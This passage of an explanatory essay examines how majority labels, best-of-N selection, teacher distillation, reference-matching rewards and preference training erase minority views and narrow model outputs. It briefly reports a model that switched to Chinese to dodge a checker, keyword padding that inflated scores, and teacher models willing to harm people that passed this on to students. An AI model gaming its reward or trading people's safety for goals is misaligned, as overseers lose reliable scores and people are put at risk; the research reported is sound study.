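For *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), Bazaid and Zubiaga collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments in that dialect were sexist, and they disagreed on 34.1% of all comments. The researchers fine-tuned two Arabic language models on majority labels, on soft labels and with one head per annotator. They then measured how far the models' predictions were from the annotators' votes, using twice the difference between the predicted and actual share of "sexist" votes.

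With soft labels, the models moved closer to the annotators on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, and further from them on unanimous comments in six. The models had become less confident about comments in general without learning which ones people dispute. For example, suppose a model trained on majority labels gives a comment a 0.9 probability of being sexist, and soft labels lower this to 0.8. If two of the three annotators called the comment sexist, the distance falls from 0.47 to 0.27. If all three did, it rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

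A separate test supports this reading. Bazaid and Zubiaga measured how often a model was more uncertain about a random contested comment than about a random unanimous one. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time, a baseline that uses only word frequencies reached 60% at best, and the best fine-tuned model reached 67%. Overall, soft labels reduced the average distance from 0.508 to 0.486 and per-annotator heads to 0.470, while scores against the majority label barely changed. Keeping the votes is therefore worthwhile, but these models learned little from three votes per comment about which comments annotators disagree on.

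Separate heads become less practical when hundreds of people label a dataset and many contribute only a few labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) instead groups annotators who tend to agree. In a Nigerian Pidgin dataset, for example, 11 annotators became three groups. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, models of these groups outperformed both majority-label training and models of individual annotators. However, Belay and colleagues graded every method against the majority label, so the result shows that minority votes help a model predict the majority but doesn't show that minority views survive in the output.

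### Mistakes that a vote should remove

Majority voting reduces the effect of annotators' mistakes. If each of three annotators independently gets a factual question wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if 10% of annotators hold a minority view, voting also cuts that view's share of the references from 10% to 2.8%. The votes look the same in both cases, so the developer needs other evidence to distinguish mistakes from minority views.

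Carelessness is the easiest problem to detect. Bazaid and Zubiaga hid 450 comments with clear answers among the rest, and each annotator got between 95.3% and 100% of them right. When 96 comments were repeated, annotators gave the same judgement 93.4% of the time on average. Yet individual annotators called anywhere from 32.4% to 55.3% of comments sexist. Since they were accurate on clear cases and consistent over time, they probably have different thresholds for sexism, although accuracy on clear cases doesn't measure judgement on borderline ones.

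HateXplain's annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues compared the highlights of pairs of annotators who disagreed about whether a post was hate speech or offensive. In 73.1% of these pairs, the words that both people highlighted made up at least 30% of all the words that either highlighted. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This makes it unlikely that most disagreements came from someone not reading the post. However, overlap by chance is more likely in short posts, which have few words to choose from, and any single 2–1 vote could still include a careless mistake.

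None of these checks would catch a person who misunderstands the task in the same way every time. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, therefore tried to work out the rules that people follow. They used 350 conversations between users and a chatbot that 123 people had rated for safety. For each rater, a program searched for simple combinations of features that predicted an "unsafe" label, such as a false claim in the conversation and a change of subject by the chatbot. The researchers compared these rules with rules fitted to experts' labels. As a check, they told GPT-4o to treat either weapons or drugs as safe, and the method recovered the difference between the two instructions from GPT-4o's labels alone.

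Oesterling and colleagues found disagreements of three kinds, each with its own remedy:

- Some raters marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. This is a mistake, and clearer instructions would address it.
- Some raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark. The experts called such replies safe, but the policy didn't say whether deflection was enough, so its authors need to decide.
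- In one conversation the user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot eventually steered the talk to Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Better instructions won't settle a difference in values, and the developer has to decide whose judgement counts.

The last two kinds overlap, as the researchers acknowledge, since clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. For most demographic groups, they also found rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A majority label would erase those judgements. But the researchers looked only for reasons to call something unsafe, so their method is less able to show when a vote overrides people more permissive than the majority.

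A developer can exclude annotators who fail the clear cases, correct misreadings of the instructions, and then keep the 2–1 splits that remain. This removes many of the mistakes that justify voting, but does not discard every minority judgement.

### The highest score

In *best-of-N selection*, a model writes N candidate answers to a prompt, a scoring program rates them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each candidate is equally likely to be one of two kinds of answer, A or B, and every A scores slightly higher than every B. With eight candidates, the developer keeps a B only if all eight are B, which has a probability of (1/2)⁸, or 1/256. The size of A's advantage makes no difference, because the choice depends only on the ranking.

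This rule can also reject the majority answer. If only one candidate in ten is A, a large enough pool will almost always contain an A, and the rule will select it.

| Candidates per prompt | B survives if half the candidates are A | B survives if a tenth are A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 66% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 43% |
| 64 | effectively 0% | 0.1% |

Real scores overlap, so some Bs will beat some As. Amin and colleagues prove that the bias can persist despite this overlap. Their condition is that, for every sufficiently high threshold, the share of Bs that exceed it is at most the share of As that exceed it, raised to a power greater than one. With a power of two, if 1% of As exceed a high threshold, at most 0.01% of Bs do.

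In the proof, the bar rises with the number of candidates, n, so that the share of As scoring above it is ln(n)/n. In an evenly split pool of 100, an average of about 2.3 As and at most 0.11 Bs score above the bar. In a pool of 1,000, the averages are about 3.5 As and at most 0.02 Bs. The chance that the top-scoring answer is an A approaches 1 as n increases, so generating more candidates makes the selection more one-sided. Amin and colleagues saw this in a simulation with three equally common kinds of answer, where increasing the pool from 8 to 128 candidates strengthened the bias towards the kind the scorer preferred.

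If As and Bs have the same distribution of scores, Bs keep their share however large the pool is. Selection depends on the highest scores rather than the average, so a kind of answer that is usually mediocre but occasionally brilliant can crowd out one that is reliably good.

On the Gold dataset, Amin and colleagues found that training on the best candidate instead of a random one lowered the average difference in meaning between the model's answers from 0.301 to 0.259. The top reward among 16 answers rose from 10.63 to 13.04, but the model fitted held-out references less well. For programming contests, variety rose from 0.326 with a random solution to 0.371 with the best one, so training on the highest-scoring answer doesn't always reduce variety. If the scorer was trained on people's preferences, using it to choose references can push the model further towards the majority.

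### One teacher or one style guide

Many developers take every reference from one teacher model instead of using the pool. If the teacher answers A 95% of the time on questions that divide people 60 to 40, about 95 of 100 references will be A. Teacher models tend to give a narrower range of answers than people do. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared maths problems and essay feedback from models with human work, and found that the models' texts were 78% more alike in wording and 51% more alike in meaning than the human texts.

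A style guide can have a similar effect when many people write the answers. If it requires a recommendation followed by three short reasons, every reference will have that shape, even when a writer would otherwise have answered with a story or a question. Requiring accuracy or clarity may be justified, but a guide that also fixes the format excludes other good answers before anyone writes them.

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how thoroughly a teacher model's habits can replace a student's own. A classifier could distinguish the answers of two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with 96.5% accuracy. After the researchers fine-tuned both models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy fell to 59.8% (guessing would give 50%). When they instead fine-tuned copies of a single base model, Qwen2.5 7B, on answers from two different teachers, the classifier told the copies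 apart 98.9% of the time.

Students can also pick up a teacher's values from training data unrelated to those values. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of a teacher model, one more willing than the other to harm people in pursuit of a goal. Both answered the same science and maths questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers. Students trained on these answers then faced workplace scenarios in which reaching a goal carried a stated risk to people. One student model avoided the harmful option 58.7% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31.0% after learning from the other. The effect persisted when a different model rewrote the answers. The researchers had built the teachers to differ, and a second pair had a weaker influence, so ordinary teachers may shift values less. Still, checking that references are correct doesn't make the choice of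 teacher neutral.

A model that supplies labels instead of full answers also has its own threshold for applying them. Bazaid and Zubiaga gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra the same definition of sexism as their annotators. On Moroccan comments, it agreed 83% to 85% of the time with the two annotators who used the "sexist" label most, but only 73% of the time with the third. It also flagged religious advice about modesty that all three annotators for the dialect had judged not sexist. A developer who replaced the annotators with this model would be siding with the two who used the label most, probably without noticing.

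It is less clear whether students become even narrower than their teachers. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites earlier work in which students inherit and amplify a teacher's lack of variety. In a case study in *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026), a coding model trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work also chose from a more concentrated set of actions than its teacher did. But *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) trained 20 students on one teacher's outputs and found slightly more variation within each student than within the teacher, though the students closely resembled one another, as expected given their shared source. Using two teachers may not preserve variety either, as *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) suggests for Olmo 3.

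A teacher model's influence can persist through later training. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, examined 12 public models descended from students of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Ten had later undergone reward-based or self-play training without any new R1 answers. The researchers identified R1 as the teacher in all 12 cases by comparing only the grammatical patterns in the models' text.

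## Rewarding a match with one reference answer

Developers can use the same prompts and reference answers for reinforcement learning instead of imitation. But the model that scores best is different from the one that scores best under imitation, and it can give a much narrower range of answers to questions that divide people.

### Why the majority answer earns the most

Take the questions that divide people 60 to 40 again, each stored with one randomly chosen person's answer. With an exact-match reward of 1 or 0, a model that says A with probability p earns on average

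0.6 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2 × p

A model that matches the 60/40 split has p = 0.6 and an average reward of 0.52, while a model that always outputs A averages 0.60. The model with the highest reward therefore never outputs B, although B makes up 40% of a fair sample of references. The table compares this reward with the log score from the discussion of imitation, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the reference.

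| Probability of A | Average exact-match reward | Average log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.48 | −0.75 |
| 60% | 0.52 | −0.67 (best) |
| 90% | 0.58 | −0.98 |
| 99% | 0.598 | −1.85 |
| 100% | 0.60 (best) | minus infinity |

When the stored answer is B, imitation always pushes the model towards B, but an exact-match reward does so only if the model says B in at least one of its attempts. The exact-match reward's average push on the score for A is 0.2 × p × (1 − p), which is positive for any p between 0 and 1. For a model that answers A 90% of the time, this is an upward push of 0.018, compared with a downward push of 0.3 under imitation.

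The same reasoning applies to any reward that scores answers one at a time. The model's expected reward is the average of the answers' scores, weighted by how often it gives each answer, and an average can't exceed its largest term. Putting all the probability on the top-scoring answer is therefore always optimal, and a mixture does equally well only if its answers tie for first place. The top-scoring answer doesn't have to be the majority view. If four views are held by 30%, 28%, 22% and 20% of the population, a model that matches those shares has an expected reward of 0.26, while one that always gives the first view has an expected reward of 0.30. Training on fairly sampled references can therefore produce the same result as taking a majority vote over them.

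A model that memorizes each stored answer earns a reward of 1 on its training questions, but with new people it does no better than a model that copies the split in people's answers. Always answering A is therefore the better rule for new questions.

A KL penalty slows the move towards A, but β has to be large to make much difference. Going from 60% to 100% A gains 0.08 in reward and adds 0.51 to the divergence, so β must exceed about 0.16 before keeping the 60/40 split scores higher than always answering A. The exact-match setup described earlier used 0.001. Even with a larger β, the best p for a model that starts at 0.6 is above 0.6, because the first small steps towards A add almost nothing to the divergence.

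### Exact match and the checker's mistakes

A program checks whether an answer matches the reference, and it often rejects correct paraphrases. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. In one audit, four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference. Another audit found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Rule-based checkers recognize 86% to 93% of correct maths answers on average, but only 35% to 58% in general science, where answers are harder to put into a standard form.

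A language model used as the checker is better at recognising correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, but it can also accept wrong answers. In one comparison on a maths benchmark, a model checker had a false-positive rate of 33.6%, while a rule-based checker had no false positives.

Even a better checker gives 0 to a correct answer that isn't equivalent to the reference. If the prompt is "Name one Spanish-speaking country" and the reference is "Mexico", then "Peru" earns 0. When references are sampled from many people, a model earns the highest average reward by always naming the country people mention most. A minority view likewise earns 0 when the reference supports the majority, and it earns 0.4 on average in the 60/40 example.

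These rejections are also predictable, so a model can learn to avoid them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the checker rejected answers in English and the model began answering in Chinese. A model whose minority answers usually fail to match can just as easily stop giving them.

### Rewarding the probability of the reference

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, do without a checker. Their method, VeriFree, lets the model write its reasoning, puts the reference in place of the model's final answer, and computes how probable the model finds it:

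reward = P(reference | prompt, reasoning)

This is exactly the chance that an answer sampled after that reasoning would match the reference word for word. VeriFree therefore has the same expected reward as strict exact match, with less random noise. On the 60/40 question, its optimum is also the same: always saying A.

Using the probability of the reference answer as the reward also penalizes paraphrases. If the reference is "8/5" and the model is nearly certain to write "1.6", the reward is close to zero. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to a maths dataset, accuracy improved only slightly, so the problem may matter little for short answers. However, they had limited their general training data to answers of fewer than seven tokens. Longer answers can be worded in many more ways, and their probabilities become tiny. A 300-token reference whose tokens each have a probability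 of 0.9 has a total probability of about 2 in 100 trillion.

To make the reward less fragile, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, average the token probabilities instead of multiplying them:

reward = [P(token 1) + … + P(token n)] / n

In their example, a reference has token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05, a change that a slight preference for a synonym could cause, multiplies the product by five but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. They also subtract the score the reference gets without any reasoning, so the reward measures only what the reasoning adds. According to Gupta and Joshi, this reward ranks a correct response above an incorrect one about 90% of the time on general questions, compared with 61% for a rule-based checker.

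Averaging gives partial credit to reasoning that leads to a paraphrase, a different correct answer or a minority view, because many of the reference's words remain probable. But partial credit doesn't protect a minority view, because training compares several attempts at the same prompt, and reasoning that leads to the reference's view still scores higher than reasoning that leads to another view.

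*DARL* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained with RLPR gave less probability to reworded but equivalent answers than models trained with the paper's own method did. But the RLPR models also gave less probability to the original references, so a preference for the reference's wording doesn't fully explain the gap.

### Rewarding the logarithm of that probability

Taking the logarithm changes the optimum:

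reward = ln P(reference | prompt, reasoning)

This reward is a proper scoring rule, so its average on the 60/40 question is highest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. A paraphrase or a different correct answer still doesn't count as a match, but the model now gets a large penalty if it gives almost no probability to a reference someone might have written. Across many sampled references, that penalty keeps minority answers in the model's distribution.

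The two rewards also weight the stored answer differently. Suppose the reference is B and the model, after its reasoning, gives B a probability of 0.1. VeriFree multiplies the direct push towards B by 0.1, while the log-probability methods leave it at full strength. Zhou and colleagues defend the smaller weight with an arithmetic example. If the model's reasoning ends with 7 apples and the reference is 6, a full push teaches the model to write "6" after reasoning that leads to 7. This objection holds when the reasoning contains a mistake. On a contested question, however, the reasoning may be a sound case for A, and the weighting then reduces the push towards B because the model gives B a low probability.

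Rewarding the logarithm of the reference answer's probability favours reasoning that stays undecided over a mixture of committed arguments. Suppose a model argues for A in 60% of its attempts and for B in 40%, ending each attempt 99% certain. Its answers match a population split 60/40 between A and B, but its average reward is −2.22, compared with −0.67 if every attempt ended at 60/40. A variant called JEPO penalises the mixture less because it averages the reference's probability over several attempts before taking the logarithm. If three attempts end 99% certain of A, one ends 99% certain of B and the reference is B, averaging first gives −1.37, while averaging the logarithms gives −3.46.

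In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared these rewards on models of about 3 billion parameters. The table shows results for a Llama model on a maths benchmark. Perplexity measures how unlikely the correct answer is under the model, and a value of 1 would mean the model gave it a probability of 100%.

| Reward | Accuracy, most probable tokens | Accuracy, sampled answers | Perplexity |
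|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 |
| Probability of the reference | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 |

This is the pattern to expect from the arithmetic. The log-probability model spreads its probability more widely, which gives the correct answer more probability when the model is wrong but lowers its accuracy by almost seven points when it samples. On maths problems, much of the extra spread goes to wrong answers.

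On long answers, the probability reward failed because the probabilities were too small to learn from. The log-probability reward did about as well as supervised fine-tuning, but the models almost stopped reasoning. On mathematical proofs, the Llama model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9. With so little reasoning, the method is close to imitating the reference answer and has the same risk of memorizing whichever answer the developer stored. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested no questions on which people disagree, so the case for using this reward on such questions still rests on a mathematical argument.

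### Rewarding shared words

BLEU, the translation score introduced earlier, can also serve as a reward. It combines the shares of an answer's single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference (p₁ to p₄):

BLEU = length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The length penalty is 1 if the answer is longer than the reference and falls below 1 if it is shorter.

Suppose the reference is "The state should make voting in national elections compulsory". The paraphrase "Citizens ought to be legally required to vote" shares no words with it, so its BLEU score is 0, or slightly more in versions that smooth out zeros. Inserting "not" before "make" reverses the reference's meaning, but the altered sentence scores 0.66 because nine of its ten words, seven of its nine pairs, five of its eight triples and three of its seven four-word sequences match the reference. BLEU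 can therefore reward a minority view that copies the reference's phrasing and give nothing to a faithful paraphrase. A different correct answer earns credit only for the words it shares with the reference.

BLEU works better than this example suggests, perhaps because long answers to the same request share names, facts and formatting. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that BLEU with five references agreed with people's choices between two chatbot answers 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with BLEU averaged 44.6 on four benchmarks, close to the 45.9 from training with a learned reward model.

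They also conclude that BLEU doesn't compromise creativity, because the model trained with BLEU scored 66.7 on creative tasks and the one trained with the reward model scored 67.2. Those scores measure the quality of one answer per prompt, so a model that told everyone the same good story could score just as well.

Chang and colleagues also found that after BLEU training, 27.1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers began with "Certainly!", as did 51.6% of a smaller Qwen model's. Fewer than 1% of the references contained the word, and the models rarely used it before training. Training with the reward model had a similar effect with "Sure!". The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning amplified a slight bias from pretraining. The repeated opening matters little in itself, but it shows that reward training can make answers more uniform in a way the references don't explain.

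### Rewarding keywords and style

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, look for selected content instead of matching every word. In their method, RLVRR, GPT-4o-mini lists the key points that an answer to the prompt should cover and picks out keywords for each point from the reference. For each key point, the score is

longest run of keywords in the same order / length of the longer keyword list

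Matched keywords must appear in the same order as in the reference, but other keywords can come between them. If the reference mentions turnout, fines and civic duty, an answer that mentions civic duty, turnout and fines keeps two of the three in order and scores 2/3. The content reward is the average of these scores over the key points. The order requirement prevents the model from raising its score by padding answers with keywords. When Jiang and colleagues only counted keywords, the model did this, and its benchmark average fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

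The other half of the reward is for style. GPT-4o-mini writes a few short programs that check whether an answer resembles the reference in features such as length, paragraphs and lists.

A paraphrase can get full marks if it keeps the reference's keywords in order, but it loses marks for synonyms. A different correct answer loses marks for using other facts and for taking another form, such as a story instead of a list. A minority view's score depends on the arguments it uses. A case against compulsory voting that discusses turnout, fines and civic duty could score well because the program can't distinguish support from opposition, but one based on freedom of conscience would score poorly if the reference never mentions that principle.

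Jiang and colleagues use three references per prompt and take the best score for each key point. This could protect different views if the references contained them. But GPT-4o-mini regenerated all the original answers in the dataset and wrote the extra references, so the three are more likely to be variations on one model's answer than a range of human opinion. Using one reference instead of three lowered the benchmark average only from 31.1 to 30.7. This comparison measures quality, and is weak evidence of what references from three people who disagreed would have added.

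To test whether RLVRR reduces diversity, Jiang and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt and computed *Self-BLEU*, which measures how much wording the answers share (lower means more varied). RLVRR scored 24.0, compared with 23.9 for a model trained with a learned reward model and 23.7 for the developer's instruction-tuned version. This is good evidence that RLVRR doesn't make wording noticeably more repetitive than those two alternatives. Its score is marginally worse than that of the model trained with a learned reward model, although Jiang and colleagues say that RLVRR enhances diversity relative to other reward strategies.

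The result doesn't show whether minority views survive. Self-BLEU would score five differently worded essays for A as varied, and would score the two sentences about voting above as similar even though they contradict each other. The benchmarks mostly test instruction following and problem solving, and the experiment includes no contested questions with a known split of human opinion. The model's tie with two other post-trained models also doesn't show that any of them is as varied as people are. Training was short, only one pass over 10,000 prompts, so it may have ended well before the model reached the narrow optimum.

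### Where one reference is enough

A single reference does little harm when the question has one right answer and the checker recognizes every way of writing it, because all correct responses then earn the same top reward. For example, both methods of counting the divisors of 196 end in 9, so both earn 1, and the reward creates no incentive to drop either.

For such questions, favouring the most common answer can even help. Suppose 10% of the stored answers to a set of arithmetic problems are wrong, and nothing in the problems predicts which. The best general strategy under exact match is to give the right answer every time, whereas the log-probability reward favours keeping 10% of the probability on wrong answers. However, exact match, like a majority vote, would also give no probability to a legitimate minority view that made up 10% of the stored answers.

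## How preference training enlarges a majority

In preference training, each stored pair of answers has a single winner, even when both answers are good, and the pair doesn't show what share of people would choose that winner. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a developer asks one randomly chosen person about each of 1,000 such pairs. A wins about 600 of them and B about 400, so the data reflect people's preferences as fairly as sampled reference answers would. But the standard training objective can turn the 60% majority into 98% of the model's answers.

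### From comparisons to a reward

In RLHF, developers fit the reward model to these comparisons, usually with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical formula from 1952:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

The gap is the reward of A minus the reward of B. A gap of 0 means that raters split evenly, and a gap of 1 means that 73% of them prefer A. The fit uses the log score, the same proper scoring rule as imitation. With enough comparisons of the two answers, the gap therefore settles where the formula reproduces the raters' split. If p is the share who prefer A,

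gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

For a 60/40 split, the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.405. At this stage, the minority's share can still be calculated from the gap, which implies that 40% of raters chose B.

In the last step, reinforcement learning maximizes this reward under a KL penalty of strength β. DPO has the same optimum in theory, so the calculation below applies to both.

### How 60/40 becomes 98/2

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out which model scores best under this objective. Suppose the starting model gives A with probability s and the trained model gives it with probability q. Shifting a little probability from B to A gains reward in proportion to the gap. It also raises the penalty, in proportion to β × [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(s/(1 − s))]. At the optimum the gain equals the cost, so

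ln(q / (1 − q)) = ln(s / (1 − s)) + gap / β

Putting in the gap from the reward model and removing the logarithms gives

q / (1 − q) = s / (1 − s) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

The trained model's odds of giving A are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β, multiplied by the model's starting odds. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so the power is usually between 10 and 100. The table uses the mildest case, β = 0.1, and a starting model that gives A and B equally often.

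| Raters who prefer A | Raters' odds | Trained odds | Trained model gives A | Effective number of answers, raters | Effective number of answers, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.22 | 7.4 | 88% | 1.98 | 1.26 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 58 | 98% | 1.92 | 1.03 |
| 80% | 4 | 1,048,576 | 99.9999% | 1.47 | 1.00 |

With β = 0.01, a 51/49 split is enough to produce 98%.

The majority also grows when the starting model already matches the population. If the starting model gives A 60% of the time, the trained model gives it 98.9% of the time, because the raters' majority multiplies odds that already favoured A. Even with β = 1, the share of A would rise from 60% to 69%.

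The formula extends to several answers if one set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all the comparisons; p then becomes the share of people who like an answer best. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on reducing income inequality in which 55% favour a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20%, 15% and 10%. With β = 0.1, a model that starts out equally likely to give each answer would, after training, recommend a higher minimum wage 99.996% of the time.

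Preference training also reduces diversity among equally correct answers. If 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, the trained model will nearly always try a construction, even on a problem that needs coordinates. Slocum and colleagues expect the same for synonyms that people have no strong preference between. An exact tie would not change the starting odds, but a 52/48 preference becomes 69/31 at β = 0.1 and gives the favored option more than 99.9% at β = 0.01.

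### What the KL penalty keeps

Under the standard method's KL penalty, no answer's probability falls to zero unless it started there, but an answer can still become very rare. At β = 0.1, B appears about once in 59 answers when 40% of raters prefer it and about once in a million when 20% do, so someone who asks the question once will almost certainly see A.

Researchers disagree about whether the penalty causes the loss of diversity. Slocum and colleagues argue that it does, because a single β controls both how closely the model follows its starting point and how widely it spreads its answers. Their alternative, Soft Preference Learning, gives each its own setting. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the loss to maximizing average reward and argue that the penalty counteracts it. The formula fits the second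 account better, since raising β always moves the result back towards the starting model.

Developers have a reason to keep β low. With β = 1 and equal starting odds, the model would reproduce the 60/40 split exactly. But it would also still give an answer with a factual mistake 20% of the time if 20% of raters had missed the mistake.

### Small differences in reward and rare correct answers

The same mathematics applies to any reward, including an exact-match check. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write the optimum as a ratio between any two answers:

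trained ratio = starting ratio × e^(difference in reward / β)

The paper's first result is that small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. If the starting model is equally likely to give two answers, and one has a reward 0.1 higher than the other, then with β = 0.001 the optimal model gives the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as often. Reward models' scores are not accurate enough to justify such a strong preference.

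The second result is that two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the starting model, whatever β is, because the exponential is then 1. In the earlier example of counting the divisors of 196, suppose the starting model factors the number 57% of the time, lists the divisors 3% of the time, and gets the answer wrong the other 40%. If exact-match training removes the errors, the shares become 95% and 5%, because factoring stays 19 times as common as listing however long training continues.

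To draw level, the rarer answer needs an extra reward of β × ln(starting ratio). At β = 0.1 the listing method would need 0.29, which corresponds to about 57% of raters preferring it. GX-Chen and colleagues show how sharply the outcome can turn on this condition. In one simulation, a familiar answer had a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one had a reward of 1. They predicted that the model's preference would switch at β ≈ 0.13, and it did switch between 0.15 and 0.10. (Their remedy, MARA, adjusts the rewards of good answers so that they tie.)

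These results describe the best possible model under the objective, and practical training usually stops before reaching it. GX-Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that the difference can be large. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on chat prompts against a learned reward model, using two common algorithms, and tested it on creative questions. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.01 before training, and afterwards it was 3.96 with one algorithm and 3.88 with the other, well within the margin of error. Variety of meaning fell by about an eighth. Neither result is close to the near-total uniformity in the table above, so the 98% is not a forecast for a particular model.

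But stopping early doesn't guarantee a milder result. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output a random number, either 1 or 2, and gave both answers the same reward. At the optimum, the two answers would have kept their starting ratio. But across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one answer, usually 1, which the starting model had favoured.

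Sinha and colleagues offer an explanation based on the path training takes. In their simplified model, each update raises an answer's score by its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the model's average reward. Suppose the model outputs 1 half the time, 2 30% of the time, and something invalid otherwise, with a reward of 1 for valid answers and 0 for invalid ones. The average reward is 0.8, so both valid answers have an advantage of 0.2. The update is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for answer 1 and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for answer 2. Answer 1's lead grows even though both answers receive the same reward, and the larger lead makes the next update more unequal.

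When training includes a KL penalty, the penalty pulls the answers back towards their starting ratio, so Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling the collapse inevitable. The push towards collapse also weakens as invalid answers disappear and the advantages shrink. Still, a model can lose variety during training before it reaches an optimum that would have preserved it.

### When disagreement is noise

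Some of the 40% who chose B may have misread the answers or clicked carelessly. If so, a model that gives A 98% of the time corrects for their mistakes. Slocum and colleagues accept that giving the majority extra weight can help when disagreement is random, as a majority vote does. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, the dataset of chatbot conversations used in several of the paper's experiments, and much of that disagreement is thought to be random.

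Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a version of the same point. Suppose each judgement reflects an answer's average value to people plus a random error, and the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Pooling the judgements is then the right thing to do, because it ranks the answers by their average value.

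Real errors don't always meet the conditions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that annotators' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was biased in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Noise of this kind doesn't cancel out, and preference training can amplify a majority that exists only because of it.

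*Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that other disagreements come from an ambiguous prompt or from different values. The amplification formula contains only p, so a developer has to separate these disagreements from mistakes beforehand, as with a majority vote.

### A taste for familiar text

Even careful raters who agree on an answer's merits may share a bias that pooling can't remove. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call it *typicality bias*, a tendency to favour familiar text. They base the idea on psychological research which found that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge easily processed statements to be truer. To measure familiarity, they use the probability that a base model gives to a text, since base models learn from an enormous body of ordinary writing. The reward is then

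reward = true merit + α × ln(base model's probability of the answer)

where a positive α means that raters favour typical answers beyond what their merit deserves.

The main test in *Verbalized Sampling* used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The test covered 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which of two base models was used to measure typicality. An increase of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied a response's odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 1.42 to 1.47.

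In a second test, Zhang and colleagues used four preference datasets to measure how often five base models gave the higher probability to the response that raters preferred. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

This second result is weak evidence of bias, because well-written text is likely to be more probable as well as better, and because GPT-4, not people, supplied the preferences in one of the datasets. The HelpSteer analysis is stronger evidence because it holds correctness fixed. But equally correct responses can still differ in clarity or completeness, so some of the measured α may reflect a reasonable preference for better writing.

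If the bias is real, it makes the position of rare answers worse. With the starting model as the measure of familiarity, the optimum becomes

trained probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true merit / β)

Two equally good answers no longer keep their starting ratio. If the starting model gives two such one-word answers 60% and 40% of the time, then with α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 the exponent is 6.7, and the first answer's share rises to 94%.

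Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, not the log-probability of the whole answer, so longer answers need a different calculation. The odds ratios still give a sense of scale. If raters favor the more typical of two equally correct answers by 1.42 to 1, training multiplies that answer's odds against the other by 1.42 to the tenth power, or about 33.

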